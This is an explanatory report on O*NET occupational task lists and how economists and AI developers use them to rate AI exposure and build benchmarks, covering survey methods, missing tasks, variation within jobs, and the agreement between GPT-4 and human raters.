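# AI capability evaluations built from occupational task taxonomies, and what they miss

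## Occupational task lists and the claims built on them

Occupational task databases break jobs down into short descriptions of what workers do. The best known is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor has published since the early 2000s for career guidance, workforce planning and research. Its entry for accountants, for example, includes the task "Process invoices for payment". Economists mark the tasks that an AI system could do or speed up, then add up the marks to estimate how much AI might affect each occupation. AI developers also use these lists as a starting point for tests of professional work, as OpenAI did with its benchmark GDPval. People then cite high estimates and test scores when arguing about which jobs AI will replace. Drawing a conclusion about a job from these task descriptions requires several assumptions, some much better supported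 by evidence than others.

### How O*NET describes an occupation

O*NET organizes its information by occupation, and its *Occupation Data* file lists 1,016 titles, each with a code and a short description. Of these, 923 have detailed data. According to O*NET's change log, *What's New?* (2026), 912 occupations had data from workers in the job or experts on it when release 31.0 came out in August 2026.

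For AI researchers, the most important detail is the task statement, a one-sentence description of something workers in an occupation do. O*NET's *Task Statements* file for release 31.0 has 18,838 of them, or about twenty per occupation, up from 18,796 in release 30.3 of May 2026. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. For instance, accountants and billing clerks both handle invoices, but the database has separate, differently worded statements for them.

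Most of the statements have ratings. O*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and uses three scales. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is an average on a scale from 1 to 5. Frequency has seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", and the file gives the percentage of answers in each. The data dictionary for release 30.3 (O*NET, 2026) shows the ratings for one task of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. All 66 respondents found the task relevant, and the 62 who rated its importance gave it an average of 4.84. After weighting, 83 percent of the frequency answers were "daily", with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50 to 96 percent because only 61 people answered.

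A task counts as core when at least 67 percent of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or more. Other tasks are supplemental. Researchers use the ratings as filters, and the choice of filter changes which tasks they study. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what workers want AI to do for them, kept only the tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

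None of the three scales records hours. A task that workers do daily may take five minutes or most of the afternoon, so anyone who needs its share of working time, or task share, has to estimate it.

Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so the statements alone do not show what occupations have in common. O*NET captures this with work activities, which are units of work that many occupations share, at three levels. The broadest are generalized activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Thinking Creatively." Below them, release 30.3 has 332 intermediate activities and 2,087 detailed ones. Each detailed activity falls under one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under one generalized activity. A task, by contrast, can involve more than one detailed activity, and every detailed activity covers several tasks. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file (DWA stands for detailed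 work activity) has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities in release 31.0.

Researchers outside the United States often use the International Labour Organization's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) or ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations. They translate between these and O*NET with crosswalks that can match one code to several.

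### The entry for accountants and auditors

Accountants and auditors held about 1.58 million US jobs in 2024, and much of their work involves documents and figures, so the occupation appears often in discussions of AI. In January 2026, its O*NET OnLine entry, *Accountants*, listed 29 task statements and 25 detailed work activities. O*NET once gave accountants their own code, 13-2011.01, but now groups them with auditors under 13-2011.00, which can cause errors when matching an older study to a newer release.

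The five tasks below range from ordinary bookkeeping to running an audit.

| Task statement | In plain terms | Detailed work activity |
|---|---|---|
| Establish tables of accounts and assign entries to proper accounts. | Set up the categories of the books and file each transaction under one of them | Prepare financial documents |
| Prepare adjusting journal entries. | Correct the books at the end of a period so that income and costs fall in the right one | Prepare financial documents |
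| Examine inventory to verify journal and ledger entries. | Check the stock against what the books record | Verify accuracy of financial information |
| Supervise auditing of establishments, and determine scope of investigation required. | Run an audit and decide how far it should go | Oversee business processes |
| Prepare detailed reports on audit findings. | Write up what the audit found | Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets |

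O*NET OnLine lists an occupation's tasks and activities separately. The link between the two bookkeeping tasks and an activity comes from *Prepare financial documents*, a page on Singulariki, an independent website that republishes O*NET data. The activities beside the inventory, supervision and report tasks are the closest in wording on the accountants' list.

"Prepare adjusting journal entries" falls under "Prepare financial documents", then under the intermediate activity "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets", and finally under the generalized activity "Documenting/Recording Information". (O*NET uses the same name for that intermediate activity and for one of the detailed activities beneath it.) The inventory check falls under a different generalized activity. Singulariki's *Verify accuracy of financial information* lists that activity under "Evaluate the quality or accuracy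 of data", which belongs to "Processing Information".

Each step up covers more occupations in less detail, sometimes much less. "Prepare financial documents" covers 16 tasks in 11 occupations. Payroll clerks prepare and file payroll tax returns, which does resemble accounting, but logistics engineers document procedures for cutting the carbon output of moving materials. A researcher who rates the activity once and applies the rating to all 16 tasks treats these as one kind of work. The official site, O*NET OnLine, also groups tasks loosely. In 2024, its *Accountants and Auditors* page listed occupations with tasks related to adjusting journal entries, and logistics engineers came first, ahead of billing clerks. Rating 2,087 activities takes far less labour than rating nearly 19,000 tasks, but the ratings are less precise.

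Frequency ratings can also mislead. Voorhees Center's *Accountants and Auditors*, using figures from the older release 26.3, lists collecting and analysing data to detect fraud and weak controls as done "more than yearly". A study that keeps only monthly tasks could therefore drop one of the main reasons for having auditors.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The practice of judging technology task by task comes from labour economics. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane treated jobs as bundles of tasks and argued that computers take over the routine ones, leaving workers with the rest. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. For example, assigning entries to accounts is fairly routine, but deciding how far an audit should go is not.

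Other economists, beginning with Joseph Zeira in 1998, built the idea into a model of how firms produce things. Production requires a set of tasks. For a given task t, a worker needs l(t) hours at wage w, and a machine needs k(t) units of machine time at price r. The firm gives the task to the machine when

r · k(t) < w · l(t)

and to the worker otherwise. Singulariki's *Accountants and Auditors* reports a median US salary of $81,680 for the occupation, or roughly $39 an hour. A half-hour task therefore costs about $20 in wages, and software that does it equally well for less will get the task.

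Workers and machines compete to do the same task, but when they do different tasks, each depends on the other's work. In the simplest version of the model, the firm needs every task done, so its output equals the output of the scarcest task, Y = min(y(1), …, y(n)). For example, an audit without a report is of no use to the client, even if the inventory check is flawless.

In a task-based model, a cheaper machine takes over tasks, but that alone doesn't determine what happens to the job. An accountant may hand over the journal entries and keep the audit. Whether firms then employ fewer accountants depends on how far costs fall, how much more accounting customers buy at the lower price, and whether new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Software can also speed up a task without taking it over, so the accountant does the same work in less time. The tasks that make up a job may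 also change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, who moved from handling cash to serving customers while their job title stayed the same.

Economists had divided work into routine and non-routine, but language models brought much non-routine cognitive work within reach of automation because they learn patterns from large bodies of text and can follow rules that nobody wrote down. Researchers could no longer tell from a task's type whether a machine could do it, so they had to assess tasks one at a time, and O*NET provided a list of them.

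AI evaluators had practical reasons to use the same source. A whole job is too large and varied to test, and an activity such as "track goods or materials" has too little detail to resemble real work. Shao and colleagues chose task statements because these describe real responsibilities that take several steps, and because the tasks within one profession differ so much. O*NET and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also both use the Standard Occupational Classification, so researchers can attach employment and wages to each occupation. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used this link in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* to compare 43 benchmarks of AI agents, containing 72,342 test tasks, with where Americans work. They mapped the test tasks to O*NET's job families and its 41 generalized activities. Until then, benchmark builders had sorted work in their own ways,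 which made benchmarks hard to compare.

A task statement does not include a standard for doing the task well. For example, "Prepare adjusting journal entries" does not specify a ledger, a deadline or a correct answer. Whoever turns it into a test has to supply all three, and those choices affect the result as much as O*NET does.

### Exposure, capability, adoption and substitution

Writers on AI and work often slide between four terms that describe different facts.

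Exposure is a rating of whether AI could substantially speed up or perform a task. A person or a language model reads a task description, such as "Prepare adjusting journal entries," and judges whether AI could help, without having to try the task. Most schemes also distinguish between help from a model alone and help that requires added software.

Capability is what a particular system does when someone uses it for a task, with given inputs and under given conditions. A model that produces correct adjusting entries from a sample ledger has shown that it can do so for similar ledgers. It may still fail on a company's real books, where many of the explanations are in employees' email.

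Adoption means that workers or firms use AI in their actual work. Researchers usually see only traces of it in chat logs and surveys, and the term "observed use" refers to those traces. The gap between exposure and observed use can be wide even for clerical work. In the 2023 rating study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, all 16 tasks under "Prepare financial documents" count as exposed, though that rating does not measure use. Singulariki reports that conversation records from the AI company Anthropic show use on 4 of them. That count is probably too low because one company's records miss what people do with other tools.

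Substitution is the actual replacement of human labour by AI in production. A firm whose accountants all use AI for their journal entries may keep them all, or it may hire fewer juniors the next year, and we cannot tell which from an exposure rating. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that exposure measures assess technical feasibility and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt the technology.

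### The steps from a task list to a claim about jobs

An argument that begins with O*NET and ends with the replacement of workers needs some or all of the following claims.

1. The list describes the work. If accountants spend much of the week on things that no statement mentions, every later figure inherits the gap. The error can go either way, since AI may be good or bad at the missing work.
2. The rating describes what AI can do. Raters may know little about closing a set of books, or little about current models, and a rating from 2023 refers to the systems of 2023.
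3. The benchmark samples the work. A test with many journal entries and no audits covers one corner of the occupation.
4. The score measures quality. Graders may prefer a well-formatted audit report to a plainer one that has the right figures.
5. Success on tasks implies success in the job. Somebody has to decide the scope of the audit before anyone checks the inventory, and a mistake there spoils the work that follows. Wang and colleagues consider it unclear how performance on existing benchmarks carries over to real jobs. Experiments with human workers offer limited help, because by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' count over 70 percent of them use simple, well-defined tasks.
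6. Success in the job implies substitution. Cost, law, customers' wishes and the demand for accounting all bear on whether a firm that could replace its accountants does so.

Few arguments use all six. Exposure studies use no benchmark or score and go directly from ratings to occupations. Benchmark builders don't need exposure ratings, because they run the model on the task and examine the output. Faulty benchmark grading therefore doesn't affect exposure studies, and a poor rating scheme doesn't affect benchmarks, but errors in the task list affect both.

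## How task lists are compiled and which work they omit

Occupational analysts wrote the first O*NET entries, and surveys of workers and other experts have updated them since, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*. The main survey has run continuously since June 2001. Any rating of these tasks for AI, or test built from them, depends on who was surveyed, when, and what they were asked.

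### How the survey works

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must approve federal surveys, and O*NET's application for March 2024 to February 2027 describes its survey method. For most of its history, the program has relied on the Establishment Method, in which a contractor, RTI International, samples workplaces and then workers inside them.

RTI starts from a commercial list of roughly 18 million US workplaces. The list gives their industry and size but not their occupations, so RTI adds government figures on which industries employ which occupations. It then samples most heavily where an occupation is common. It handles 30 to 50 occupations at a time, grouped by industry, because one call to a construction firm may reach both carpenters and plumbers.

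A workplace's chance of selection is proportional to a size measure:

S(i) = w(i) · Σ f(j) · M(i, j)

M(i, j) is the estimated number of workers in occupation j at workplace i, and the sum runs over all occupations in the group. f(j) is the number of people the survey needs from occupation j divided by the number who work in it nationally. w(i) is a weight that corrects for an earlier random draw from the big list. The formula gives workplaces with rare occupations a higher chance of selection. If the survey needs 20 people from each occupation, f is 20 in 1.58 million for accountants and 20 in 20,000 for a hypothetical occupation with 20,000 workers. One worker in the smaller occupation then adds as much to a workplace's chance as 79 accountants.

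The survey deliberately leaves out some workers. Employment data suggested that a few bricklayers work in hospitals, but when interviewers asked hospitals about bricklayers, they annoyed their contacts and lost credibility. RTI now looks only in the industries and workplace sizes where an occupation is most common, provided these cover at least 50 percent of its workers. To see whether this distorts the results, staff took 18 occupations for which they had covered at least 80 percent of workers and recalculated the estimates with coverage reduced to half the workforce. The differences were small and fell evenly on both sides of zero. This is reassuring about common settings, but it provides little evidence about workers in the rarest ones, whom even the fuller sample could have missed.

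Each sampled worker fills in one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work context, and also rates the occupation's tasks. The survey aims for 20 completed copies of each and may stop recruiting once it expects to get 15. Because respondents to all three questionnaires rate tasks, the shuttle drivers' task ratings come from 66 people.

For occupations that are small, new or hard to find, O*NET recruits occupation experts instead. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have been active in it within the past six months. About 75 percent of occupations were surveyed through workplaces, according to an older description of the program quoted in *Summary Brief ONET* (2020). Since then, response rates have fallen among both workplaces and workers. O*NET is responding by using experts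 more often and, if funding allows, contacting more workplaces.

Expert panels can be small. In O*NET's sample data, 20 experts rated the engineering task "Collect data through direct observation of work activities or witnessing the conduct of tests". A core task must meet a 67 percent relevance threshold, so at least 14 of the 20 must call this one relevant. A single answer can therefore decide whether a researcher who keeps only core tasks includes it.

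Analysts still link tasks to detailed work activities and rate the abilities that each occupation requires. A 2010 review by the US National Academies found that the analysts' ability scales had hardly changed since O*NET's prototype and caused problems for people who used the data. These problems can also affect AI studies that use the ability ratings. Task ratings avoid some of them because workers can more easily judge how often they prepare invoices than how much "deductive reasoning" their jobs take.

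### How old the entries are

Between 2007 and 2025, O*NET published new survey data once a year, usually for about 100 occupations. The schedule in O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists 80 occupations for 2022 and 78 for 2025. By the end of 2025 the survey had reached 895 occupations, 776 of them more than once. At 100 a year, surveying the whole list once takes about nine years. Release 31.0 in August 2026 was unusually large, with new task ratings for 205 occupations.

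The schedule also shows roughly how much of the list predates modern AI tools. O*NET updated 90 occupations in August 2023, 101 in 2024 (21 of them only for abilities and skills) and 78 in 2025. With the 205 from 2026, at most 453 occupations have new task ratings, and fewer if any were updated twice. At least half of the 911 rated occupations therefore still rely on survey data from August 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release that November.

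When workers rate a fixed list of tasks, their ratings can show that a task has faded but can't reveal one missing from the list. O*NET adds missing tasks separately as "emerging tasks", and release 31.0 has new ones for 49 occupations. An earlier release used a different method. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, a combination of AI and subject experts identified emerging tasks involving drones for 55 occupations.

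An O*NET release can update hundreds of occupations without updating their task ratings. The change log lists 923 updated occupations for release 30.1 and 886 for release 30.2, but these updates covered other data, such as work styles, interests and job titles. Each row of the task statement file has its own date and source, so researchers can check the age of a task.

### What interviews with workers turned up

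Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built the task list in *TaskNet* from workers' own descriptions of what they do, rather than asking workers to rate existing statements. An automated system interviewed 132 workers in six occupations, which gave 2,726 separate task reports, or about 20 per person. Software then standardized the reports and merged them into 202 statements.

Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202 statements, but as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, this doesn't mean that the public database now includes them. The approval also wasn't fully independent, since Phil Lewis, one of the six authors, does research for O*NET. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

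TaskNet contains 202 task statements for the six occupations, roughly 34 each, while O*NET lists 118, about 20 each. Of the TaskNet statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET, 58 refined an existing description, and the other 65 presumably matched existing descriptions.

The researchers then checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews were not used to build TaskNet, and against the activities that employers mention in job postings. Neither list had drawn on these sources. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026).

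| Source of tasks to be matched | Share matched by TaskNet | Share matched by O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from workers not used to build TaskNet | 89% | 79% |
| Activities in employers' job postings | 72.5% | 70.2% |

O*NET misses about a fifth of the tasks workers report doing, and TaskNet covers roughly half of those. But this comparison favours TaskNet, because the reports came from the same kind of interview used to compile it. When the two lists are compared against job postings instead, the gap between them shrinks to 2.3 percentage points. Employers, however, advertise the duties they want to highlight and leave out much of the daily routine, so the true gap may lie somewhere between the two estimates. All these percentages also depend on a judgement about when two differently worded sentences describe the same task.

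The count of 79 missing statements gives every task equal weight, however few people do it, while the 79 percent coverage figure is based on workers' reports and so gives more weight to common tasks. Both figures can be right if O*NET includes most of the common work but lacks many tasks that fewer people mention.

New technology explains little of the gap. A post by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, attributes five new or reshaped tasks to AI adoption, according to EconoTimes. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated material in legal work. Most of the 137 new or refined statements therefore have some other explanation, and much of the work they describe may have existed all along.

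When the researchers recalculated AI exposure with the longer lists, some estimates rose and others fell, depending on how many of the added tasks were exposed. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks and raters consider 10 of them, or 50 percent, exposed. Interviews then add 14 tasks. If two of the new tasks are exposed, the share falls to 12 out of 34, or 35 percent. If twelve are, it rises to 22 out of 34, or 65 percent. The estimate stays the same only if the missing tasks are exposed at the same rate as the listed ones, which a researcher can't check from the original list alone.

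TaskNet covers six of more than 900 occupations, with an average of 22 interviews in each. Nobody knows yet whether the gap is similar in other occupations, such as nursing or electrical work. AI-assisted software did much of the processing, so errors in merging reports could carry through to the final statements.

### Different work under the same title

Even a complete list of tasks for an occupation wouldn't describe any one worker's job. O*NET acknowledges in its survey documentation that its estimates are meant to help users tell one occupation from another and may miss finer contrasts, such as how the same job differs between industries.

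By definition, up to a third of the workers in an occupation may not do a given core task at all, so people in the same occupation can have quite different jobs. O*NET publishes a separate percentage for each task, so its data don't show how often the same person does two given tasks. If two tasks are each relevant to 67 percent of workers, the share who do both could be anywhere from 34 to 67 percent. An AI system that handles both tasks would matter a great deal to workers who do both and less to the others.

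In *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013), David Autor and Michael Handel used a representative survey that asked workers about their own tasks. They found that analytical, routine and manual tasks varied substantially among people in the same occupation, and that these differences helped to predict wages.

Job advertisements show the same pattern among Chinese accountants. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), an analysis of 750 million ads, found that core bookkeeping made up 68 percent of the tasks mentioned for accountants in the lowest pay band and 49 percent in the highest, where compliance and data analysis made up more of the list. Production workers differed even more. Their estimated exposure to language models was about 0.17 in the lowest pay band and 0.48 in the highest, because the better-paid ads listed quality documentation and coordination rather than assembly, so a single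 score for "production worker" would describe neither group. Actual duties may differ from those advertised, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a gap this large between pay bands.

American data have similar examples in less technical work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *78 percent of amusement and recreation attendants were required to interact verbally* reports the share whose jobs required talking to the public every few minutes. The other 22 percent had the same job title without that requirement.

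The bureau also runs the Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers about particular jobs and records their tasks as loosely structured text. The text preserves differences that a standard list leaves out, but it is hard to analyse. *Work from Home*, a study of which tasks go with telework, used a language model that compares the meaning of sentences to sort the entries into O\*NET's work activities. This made the jobs comparable but lost some of the detail.

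Workers who do much the same tasks can also do them differently. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it.

### Statements that cover too much

A rater has to give one answer for each task statement, and even an accurate statement can be too broad for that. "Prepare adjusting journal entries" covers both the monthly entry for depreciation, which usually follows a fixed formula, and the allowance for customers who won't pay, which requires a judgement about those customers.

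AI research has the same problem, and its differences are measurable. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that delivers a trained model's answers to users. A broad statement such as "develop and operate machine learning systems" would cover both kinds of task. No single rating could be right for both, and an average would hide the part of the work where the agents usually fail.

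In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposed a task list specifically for AI research, so that people could follow the automation of that work step by step. Such a list could be useful to AI companies, because an occupation-wide list will contain few tasks specific enough to compare with their own records.

Robotics researchers need even finer detail. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) started from 169 O*NET statements for seven construction occupations, 137 of which involved physical movement. The statements don't describe the small movements that a robot could learn and recombine, so the researchers looked for these in instructional videos. They kept 30 videos that showed the work clearly and matched them to the statements they illustrated. The taxonomy covered 91 of the 169 statements,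 including the 32 that involve no movement, so about 59 of the 137 physical tasks had a usable video.

If O*NET divided each task statement into five, it would have more than 94,000 statements, and the questionnaire that some workers already decline would be five times as long. More precise statements may also describe fewer people's work, because finer tasks vary more from one workplace to the next. Most accountants prepare adjusting entries, but fewer prepare them in a particular program for a particular kind of client.

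### Why researchers still use O*NET

Researchers who object to O*NET's coverage still tend to borrow its categories. The telework study sorted its text into O*NET activities, the construction taxonomy began with O*NET statements, and the Chinese job-ad project describes its result as a dynamic O*NET for China. Each had a richer source for its own purpose, but none had another list as broad, free to the public and consistent across occupations. O*NET uses the same rating scales for accountants and shuttle drivers, so a study can compare them, and studies with conflicting results can still refer to the same tasks.

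TaskNet also provides evidence in O*NET's favour. Its interviews with workers recovered 75 percent of the 118 tasks that O*NET lists for the six occupations. The remaining 30 or so may be obsolete, but some could equally be tasks that the 22 people interviewed per occupation forgot to mention. Workers describing their everyday work can easily forget an annual audit or a year-end filing, and a questionnaire that lists these tasks would remind them. Interviews, in turn, can reveal tasks that are missing from the questionnaire.

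Old entries may be less outdated than their age suggests, at least where AI is concerned. In the Chinese job ads from 2022 to 2026, the mix of tasks within surviving occupations stayed roughly the same, and the tasks most exposed to AI did not generally disappear. If American jobs have changed as little, a list from 2021 may still describe much of the work, though it will lack newer tasks.

Gaps in a task list matter more for some claims than for others. A list that misses a fifth of what workers report can still be used to compare office work with construction, as long as the omissions don't differ much between the two. The same gap is a much bigger problem for a claim that AI can do most of what accountants do. Better lists are feasible for such cases, since TaskNet used about 75 people per occupation, including both interviewees and raters, and O*NET already aims for about 60 in its workplace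 survey.

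## Rating tasks for exposure to AI

Researchers have drawn on experts, patents, online crowd workers and, since 2023, language models to rate tasks for exposure. Each source provides only indirect evidence of what AI can do.

### Measures from before ChatGPT

Some of the earliest scores skipped tasks altogether. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019), in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, linked advances in AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and strategic games, to the human abilities that jobs require. In outline, the score for occupation k is

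score(k) = Σ_j w(j, k) · Σ_i p(i) · r(i, j)

Here p(i) is progress in application i, as assessed by experts at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. r(i, j) is how closely application i relates to ability j, according to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. w(j, k) is the importance of ability j in occupation k, taken from O\*NET. The exercise covered 10 applications, 52 abilities and about 800 occupations, according to slides by Seamans (2024). In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced the AI Occupational Exposure score, the version most people now use, and extended it to industries and counties.

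A high score means an occupation relies on abilities close to the areas where AI has advanced. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries scored highest. Accountants get one score for the whole occupation, which doesn't distinguish making journal entries from deciding the scope of an audit.

Michael Webb of Stanford University gave tasks higher scores the more they overlapped with AI patents. He found the patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", pulled verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose" and "disease" out of their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task statements. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he got 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents. He then combined the task scores into occupation scores using O\*NET's importance ratings.

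Webb's score shows that inventors have patented AI for something worded like the task. Anyone can check the matching by hand, which isn't true of most later methods. But a patent on preparing journal entries would match the accountants' task statement, while one on "ledger reconciliation" might not, even if the invention did the same work. The score also counts patented inventions, many of which never work well enough to sell.

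Later studies replaced word pairs with language software that compares the meaning of whole texts. In *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) linked job tasks to 3,237 US patents from 2015 to 2022. They also calculated how disruptive each patent was, meaning how far later inventions built on it instead of on its predecessors.

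Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, asked crowd workers to rate each of O\*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities by marking their agreement with 23 statements on a five-point scale. An activity is more suitable for machine learning if, for example, its inputs and results are measurable enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The researchers then applied the activity ratings to 18,156 tasks and 964 occupations.

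They found that most occupations had some suitable tasks and that few, if any, had only suitable ones, and concluded that machine learning would lead to redesigned jobs more than to full automation. The ranking of occupations is less reliable than that conclusion, because half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, and small errors in the crowd's ratings could move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

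Economists often used these measures together. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study by Autor, Daron Acemoglu and others, used all three because each is based on different assumptions about what AI can do. Those assumptions were about the AI of the 2010s. In 2018, animal scientists had the second-lowest score for suitability for machine learning, after massage therapists. Five years later, human raters put animal scientists among the five occupations most exposed to language models.

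### The test of halving completion time

That later rating comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The title uses the same abbreviation for OpenAI's models and for what economists call "general-purpose technologies". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, had co-written the machine-learning rubric.

"GPTs are GPTs" counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as unchanged if a third party, usually whoever receives the work, wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The paper calls the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but the researchers chose it because raters could easily apply it. They also set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of raters' estimates.

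Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and a model that could take in about 2,000 words. The model had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters then placed each task in one of four classes.

| Class | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model can't halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of contact in person | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
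| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can halve the time | Writing, editing, translating, summarizing medium-length documents |
| E2, exposure through added software | The model alone is not enough, but software built on it could halve the time | Summarizing longer documents, searching an organization's records |
| E3, exposure through images | The worker also needs a system that can view or create images | Reading text from PDFs, editing digital pictures |

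The authors kept E3 separate to make rating easier and merged it with E2 in their analysis.

The rubric's worked examples show how much room raters have for judgement. Computer scientists' task of applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology is E1 because a model can learn the theory in training. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2 because a person must still make the final decision. Negotiating a contract is also E2 because each side could write down its view and have a model settle the dispute, although many people would first have to accept this way of negotiating. E2 therefore includes tasks that depend on software nobody has built, provided that a rater finds the software "easy to imagine".

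### The 2023 results

The study used an O\*NET release with 19,265 tasks. Human raters labelled every detailed work activity and some of the tasks. The authors labelled the plainly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 then labelled every task together with its occupation.

Human raters labeled 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 labeled 14 percent. When added software and image tools were counted, the shares rose to 47 and 56 percent, respectively.

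The best-known results are that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. In both figures, tasks that need added software count half as much as directly exposed ones. By the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a model alone, while 49 percent had at least half exposed if tasks that need added software counted in full. Most of the gap between those two figures depends on guesses about future products.

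Survey researchers, writers and interpreters ranked highest in the human ratings, each with a score above 80 percent. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roof bolters in mines, had no exposed tasks on any of the study's measures. With software counted in full, GPT-4 labelled every task exposed in 86 occupations, while the human raters did so in 15. For accountants and auditors, who were among the 86, this means only that tools could make each of their listed tasks much faster.

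Researchers were still using these labels in 2026. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) compared their new ratings with the labels and warned that people reuse old exposure data because it is convenient, standardized and widely cited. AI agents in 2026 can browse the web and work in office software, so the 2023 line between E1 and E2 is out of date.

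### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

Eloundou and colleagues' case for using a model as a rater depends on how well the model agreed with people. Their comparison gives two quite different results, depending on which tasks count as exposed. The last column below shows the agreement expected by chance, given the shares of tasks that the humans and GPT-4 labelled exposed.

| Tasks counted as exposed | Agreement between humans and GPT-4 | Correlation | Agreement expected by chance |
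|---|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 80.8% | 0.22 | about 75% |
| E1, E2 and E3 | 82.1% | 0.65 | about 50% |

Humans and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure (E1) for 81 percent of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86), because most tasks are not directly exposed. The same figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to about a third of the tasks that humans had labelled E1. Humans and GPT-4 broadly agreed on which tasks language models might eventually speed up, but mostly disagreed on which ones a chatbot could already speed up.

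GPT-4's scores also depended on the rubric's wording. When the researchers gave it a slightly different version, its scores matched its earlier ones for 76 percent of tasks, with the software classes again counting half. They had also adjusted the prompt to agree better with a sample of their own labels, so some of GPT-4's agreement with people came from that adjustment.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. When rating work activities, the raters mostly didn't know which occupations were involved. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, gets a single label, though it covers both cashing cheques at a casino and emailing a receipt from an online shop.

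Humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating the same kinds of tasks. These included meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and decisions that need a person's judgement by law or custom. Tasks that ordinary software already handles, such as making reservations, were also hard to rate because it was unclear what a language model would add. The disputed cases often depend on how people and institutions would respond to AI, which a rating of technical feasibility is supposed to leave out.

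### What a model's rating rests on

When a language model rates a task such as "Prepare adjusting journal entries", the rating comes from patterns in its training text, which includes accounting manuals and a lot of speculation about AI and jobs. That text ends at some date, so the model has no information about newer AI systems unless someone supplies it.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that language models' ratings probably reflect common narratives in the training text more than a grounded assessment of the work. A model may also overestimate or underestimate its own abilities. They found that almost no studies had repeated the ratings with different models, and the one that had, on Chinese occupations, gave reason for caution. They also object that human experts haven't validated the ratings. This is too strong for the 2023 study, which collected human ratings alongside GPT-4's,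 though its raters were experts in language models, not in the occupations.

The main argument for using models is practical. At two minutes a task, one person would need about 640 hours to rate the 19,265 tasks once, and a study needs several raters. A model can rate them all cheaply, apply one rubric throughout, and repeat the ratings when the rubric or the technology changes. The International Labour Organization used a model to rate the tasks in its own classification of occupations, for which no large set of human ratings was available, and asked it to justify each answer.

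However, models give repeatable labels only under fixed conditions. When Mouchel and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1, more than 20 percent of the labels changed. Keeping the temperature at 0 avoids this, but repeatable answers can still be wrong.

Model ratings agree with human raters on overall exposure closely enough to be useful for roughly mapping which kinds of work AI could affect. The case for using them to judge a single task, or what a chatbot can do today, is much weaker.

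### Ratings tied to retrieved evidence

Mouchel and colleagues want policymakers to stop accepting exposure scores based only on what a model learned in training. They propose that researchers base ratings on outside evidence, let others inspect the reasoning, and repeat the ratings as AI changes.

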